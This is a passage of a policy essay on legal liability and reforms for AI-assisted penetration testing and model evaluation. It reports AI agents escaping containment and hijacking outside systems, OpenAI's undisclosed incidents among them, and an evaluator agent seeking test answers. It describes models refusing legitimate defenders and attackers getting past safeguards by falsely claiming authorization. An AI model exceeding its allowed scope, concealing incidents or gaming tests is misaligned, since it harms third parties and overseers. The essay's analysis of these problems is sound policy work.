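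By this reasoning, a penetration tester who runs an agent on their own laptop is the one who accesses the client's systems, just as if they had run an ordinary script. But the court said it was not creating new rules for AI agents. Perplexity's assistant needed a user's direction, so the ruling does not settle who accesses a computer when an agent runs on the AI company's servers or chooses a target that nobody named. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) quotes the judges as noting that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

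Prosecutors' choices add to the uncertainty. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a consensus that OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not violate the CFAA when their agents broke into other companies. It also quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that the Justice Department might be more eager to bring charges if a Chinese company's agents had done the same. If prosecutors do consider who the defendant is, a lone researcher whose agent escapes can't assume they will be as lenient as they have been with OpenAI.

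The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives good-faith researchers another reason to worry, because it makes AI-assisted hacking a priority for prosecutors and contains no exception for research. A tester with valid permission is not accessing anything illegally, but a researcher who uses AI to check a stranger's server in good faith comes within the order's wording, even though prosecutors should decline the case under the 2022 charging policy. The relevant part is headed "Protection Against Criminal Actors", which suggests that the President did not have this researcher in mind.

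Supporters of new protection can also point to the AI companies' contracts, which may require a verified user to cover the provider's losses if a test goes wrong. Verification does not protect the user from anyone's claims, and a small consultancy has little power to negotiate the terms. Users can also lose access when they most need it, as some OpenAI users did in August 2026. This is a bigger problem for incident responders, who have to deal with an intrusion as it happens, than for penetration testers, who can usually postpone a test.

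Attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse their requests. According to Bianco, state-sponsored hackers banned by AI companies moved to models they ran themselves. Bianco concluded that restrictions on hosted models increasingly slow down only defenders.

However, Bianco also wrote that open-weight models had closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, a defender who can run one loses little when a hosted model refuses a request. The argument is therefore strongest for organizations that lack the staff and hardware to run one, and it supports giving them access to a model rather than protecting them from prosecution.

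### The case against it

The simplest objection to AI-specific protection is that permission already decides whether a test is legal. A client's permission covers an exploit written by a model as well as one written by hand, and using AI does not excuse an attack without permission. Leonard Bailey told Johnson that hacking laws are supposed to be "technology neutral", which also counts against a special exemption. Two researchers who run the same test should have the same legal protection even if only one uses a model.

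This argument is persuasive for writing exploits and analyzing logs, where a person decides what to do with the model's answer, but less so for an agent that chooses its own targets. The CFAA depends on what a person intended, and perhaps no one intended the agent to access that particular target.

A second problem is fraud. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* summarizes a Cisco Talos study of attackers' own logs, which found that attackers often get past a model's safeguards by claiming to have permission. A rule that made AI companies accept a user's word would therefore help criminals as well as defenders. Convective, which sells AI services, recommends checking permission in a separate system that the conversation can't influence.

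Fraud is a smaller threat to a legal defense than to controls on model access, because a court can read the contract and question the client. It would be reasonable for courts to treat honest testers generously while AI providers still require proof before giving them a model with fewer blocks.

Some critics of the blocks favor open-weight models over new legal protection. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that the Hugging Face case showed how open models make defense easier. He wants to protect open models from restrictive laws. That would preserve a fallback for companies like Hugging Face, but a rural clinic in the middle of an attack still couldn't set up a large model in time.

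AI companies can also argue that they should be free to refuse dangerous work. Even Ng accepts that models should refuse some requests, including those for clearly criminal acts. A company forced to answer a request it distrusted might help an attacker and then face a lawsuit from the victim.

The best reply is that so few companies make these decisions. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* describes the handful of large developers as "the chokepoint for everyone else". A defender refused by two or three companies may have no comparable hosted model left. This supports a duty to explain refusals and review them quickly, but it does not justify making the companies answer every lawful request, since they often can't tell which requests are lawful.

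### Six possible reforms

The proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover only parts of the problem, and several were made for people who test AI systems rather than people who use AI to test other systems.

| Reform | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|
| Extend the Justice Department's policy | HackerOne has pressed for guidance on tests of AI systems; covering tests done with AI is an option considered here |
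| Create a statutory defense | Portugal has enacted one for security research and Britain has promised one; an American defense that deals with AI agents is an option considered here |
| Define a cyberattack by lack of authorization | disclose.io recommends it and Connecticut has enacted it |
| Give immunity to providers that help verified defenders | An option considered here |
| Guarantee emergency access with a right of appeal | An option considered here |
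| Create a conditional safe harbor for evaluators | *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends conditional protection; a version with duties to contain agents and report escapes is an option considered here |

#### Extending the Justice Department's policy

In April 2024, security experts were already asking the Justice Department to protect people who test AI (McLaughlin, 2024, *Justice Department is being urged to protect researchers testing AI platforms*). For people who use AI for testing, a short clarification might be enough, because the 2022 policy places no conditions on tools. The department could state that a researcher who sets sensible limits for an agent does not intend any access outside those limits. It could also explain when a warning that only the agent has read counts as a warning to the researcher.

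This would mostly help independent researchers who test without permission. A penetration tester who stays within a valid scope doesn't need the policy, and an evaluator would still have trouble meeting its requirement that the work be solely about finding or fixing a flaw.

Someone could abuse the clarification by writing strict limits for an AI agent, letting it exceed them across thousands of servers, and claiming the work was research. Prosecutors would need to ask whether the limits actually restricted the agent and whether anyone was monitoring the logs.

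The department could issue the guidance without Congress but could withdraw it just as easily. Like the original policy, the guidance would not affect civil lawsuits or state hacking laws, some of which are even broader than the CFAA, according to EFF's *DOJ’s New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022).

#### A statutory defense

EFF wanted Congress or the courts to narrow the CFAA. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made a more specific proposal for people who test AI systems. It pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but does not yet do the same for AI safety research.

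An American statutory defense could bind judges and apply to civil claims as well as prosecutions. Congress could also extend it to charges under state law, which the Justice Department can't do through its policy.

Agents would make proportionality, one of the usual conditions, harder to judge. Belgium and Portugal require testing to be proportionate, which is fairly easy to assess when a researcher examines one website. An agent, however, could send a single harmless request to each of 50,000 websites. No owner would suffer much, but thousands of security teams might spend time investigating the same researcher. A legal defense written today should therefore limit the scale of uninvited testing, or at least require the agent to identify the person responsible for it.

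The person most likely to abuse this protection is a data thief who is caught before selling anything and claims to have been preparing a report. A short reporting deadline, like Belgium's, makes that claim harder to defend.

A legal defense for people who look for flaws would not protect a responder who enters an attacker's server, or an evaluator whose agent was looking for test answers. It also would not make a model answer their requests.

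#### A definition based on authorization

Legislators could adopt Connecticut's approach by adding a few words to a bill. Pennsylvania legislators could include the definition from the start, because as of August 2026 they had circulated a memo about AI-enabled cyberattacks but had not published any bill text.

The definition gives AI developers one less reason to treat an authorized penetration test as part of a catastrophic risk. It is also hard to abuse, because it gives nobody a right to use a model, and a criminal who forges a signed scope document is still attacking without authorization.

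A developer could still block the same exploit after the law changed, so the definition would be more useful alongside a way to verify testers. It would not change anyone's liability under the CFAA.

#### Immunity for providers

AEI's *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?* describes the liability protection for companies that share threat information. Following that precedent, a similar law could protect an AI company that properly verified a defender, relaxed its blocks and later discovered that the defender had misused the model.

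*Amazon v. Perplexity* may already protect providers in some cases, because the user is the one who accesses the computer. But Ropes & Gray warned that the result might differ if an AI agent contacted another company's servers without going through the user's device, as some hosted agents may do. The AI Agent Accountability Act would also make providers more wary of relaxing their blocks.

Congress could grant providers immunity on the condition that they don't make verified users pay for the consequences of honest mistakes. That would directly address the complaint about contracts.

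A careless provider could abuse the protection by approving almost everyone who paid. Victims would bear the losses because they could no longer sue the company best able to compensate them. Congress could reduce the problem by limiting immunity to providers that check that their users are authorized, monitor for misuse, and cut off access when they find it.

Immunity would remove one reason for an AI company to refuse a defender, but the company could still refuse for other reasons. Temporary immunity would also be unreliable because its renewal could be blocked. According to AEI, Senator Rand Paul blocked a simple renewal of the information-sharing law because he was unhappy with CISA's past work on misinformation.

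#### Emergency access and appeals

The executive order offers small defenders some help. It directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to make it easier for users such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. But the order does not set a deadline for giving access during an attack or create a right to appeal a refusal.

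An emergency scheme could give an organization under attack a decision on access within hours. The access would expire after perhaps two weeks and would cover reading logs and decoding malware but not writing exploits. If the provider refused or suspended the organization, a person with the power to restore access would review the decision the same day.

Of the six reforms, this one would most directly address the problem Hugging Face had in July 2026. It would also help organizations that had not applied for verified access in advance.

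An attacker might invent an incident and submit their own malware to learn how easily defenders could understand it. CISA or an established incident response firm could confirm whether an attack was real, but this would take time the victim may not have.

The scheme also needs a means of enforcement. If providers joined voluntarily, they could leave or ignore the reviewer. The government could instead make participation a condition of its contracts with AI companies, but providers without such contracts could still stay out. Either way, the scheme would not help penetration testers or evaluators.

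#### A safe harbor for evaluators

Above the Law compares testing a model without safeguards to removing a car's brakes for a crash test. It argues that switching off safeguards is not in itself criminally reckless, because the AI industry routinely does so to measure what a model can do. This is reasonable, but a crash test happens on a closed track. A safe harbor for evaluators should therefore depend on how well they contain the agent rather than on whether its safeguards are on.

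An evaluator might qualify for protection by checking the isolation before every run, monitoring the agent live, stopping at the first sign of an escape and promptly telling anyone affected. Harvard Gazette (2026) quotes a similar idea for ordinary software, under which companies would be liable for a bad outcome only if they skipped basic precautions, such as using the current secure version of an open-source package.

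The duty to report would fill a gap in current law. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May 2026, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. OpenAI did not disclose either incident until outside researchers found them, and it probably had no legal duty to disclose them. The laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports only of catastrophic harm or of deception that materially increases the risk of it. Under a conditional safe harbor, an evaluator who hid a smaller incident would lose protection.

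AI companies could abuse legal protection for AI-assisted security work by calling ordinary product work an evaluation. A company could also write a good containment plan and then fail to follow it, so its logs would be better evidence of containment than the plan.

A fixed list of precautions would soon go out of date. The computer scientist James Mickens told the Harvard Gazette that the scheme for ordinary software might be easier to describe than to carry out, especially as security threats change. Evaluators would need to reconsider their precautions for each new model, and the UK institute admitted it had not done this quickly enough.

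The safe harbor should leave victims free to sue for negligence, and it would not require developers to give evaluators access. Some legal experts believe any criminal investigation of the recent incidents would face an extremely high burden, the Associated Press reported. Protection from prosecution would therefore matter much more to evaluators if Congress made reckless use of an AI agent a crime.
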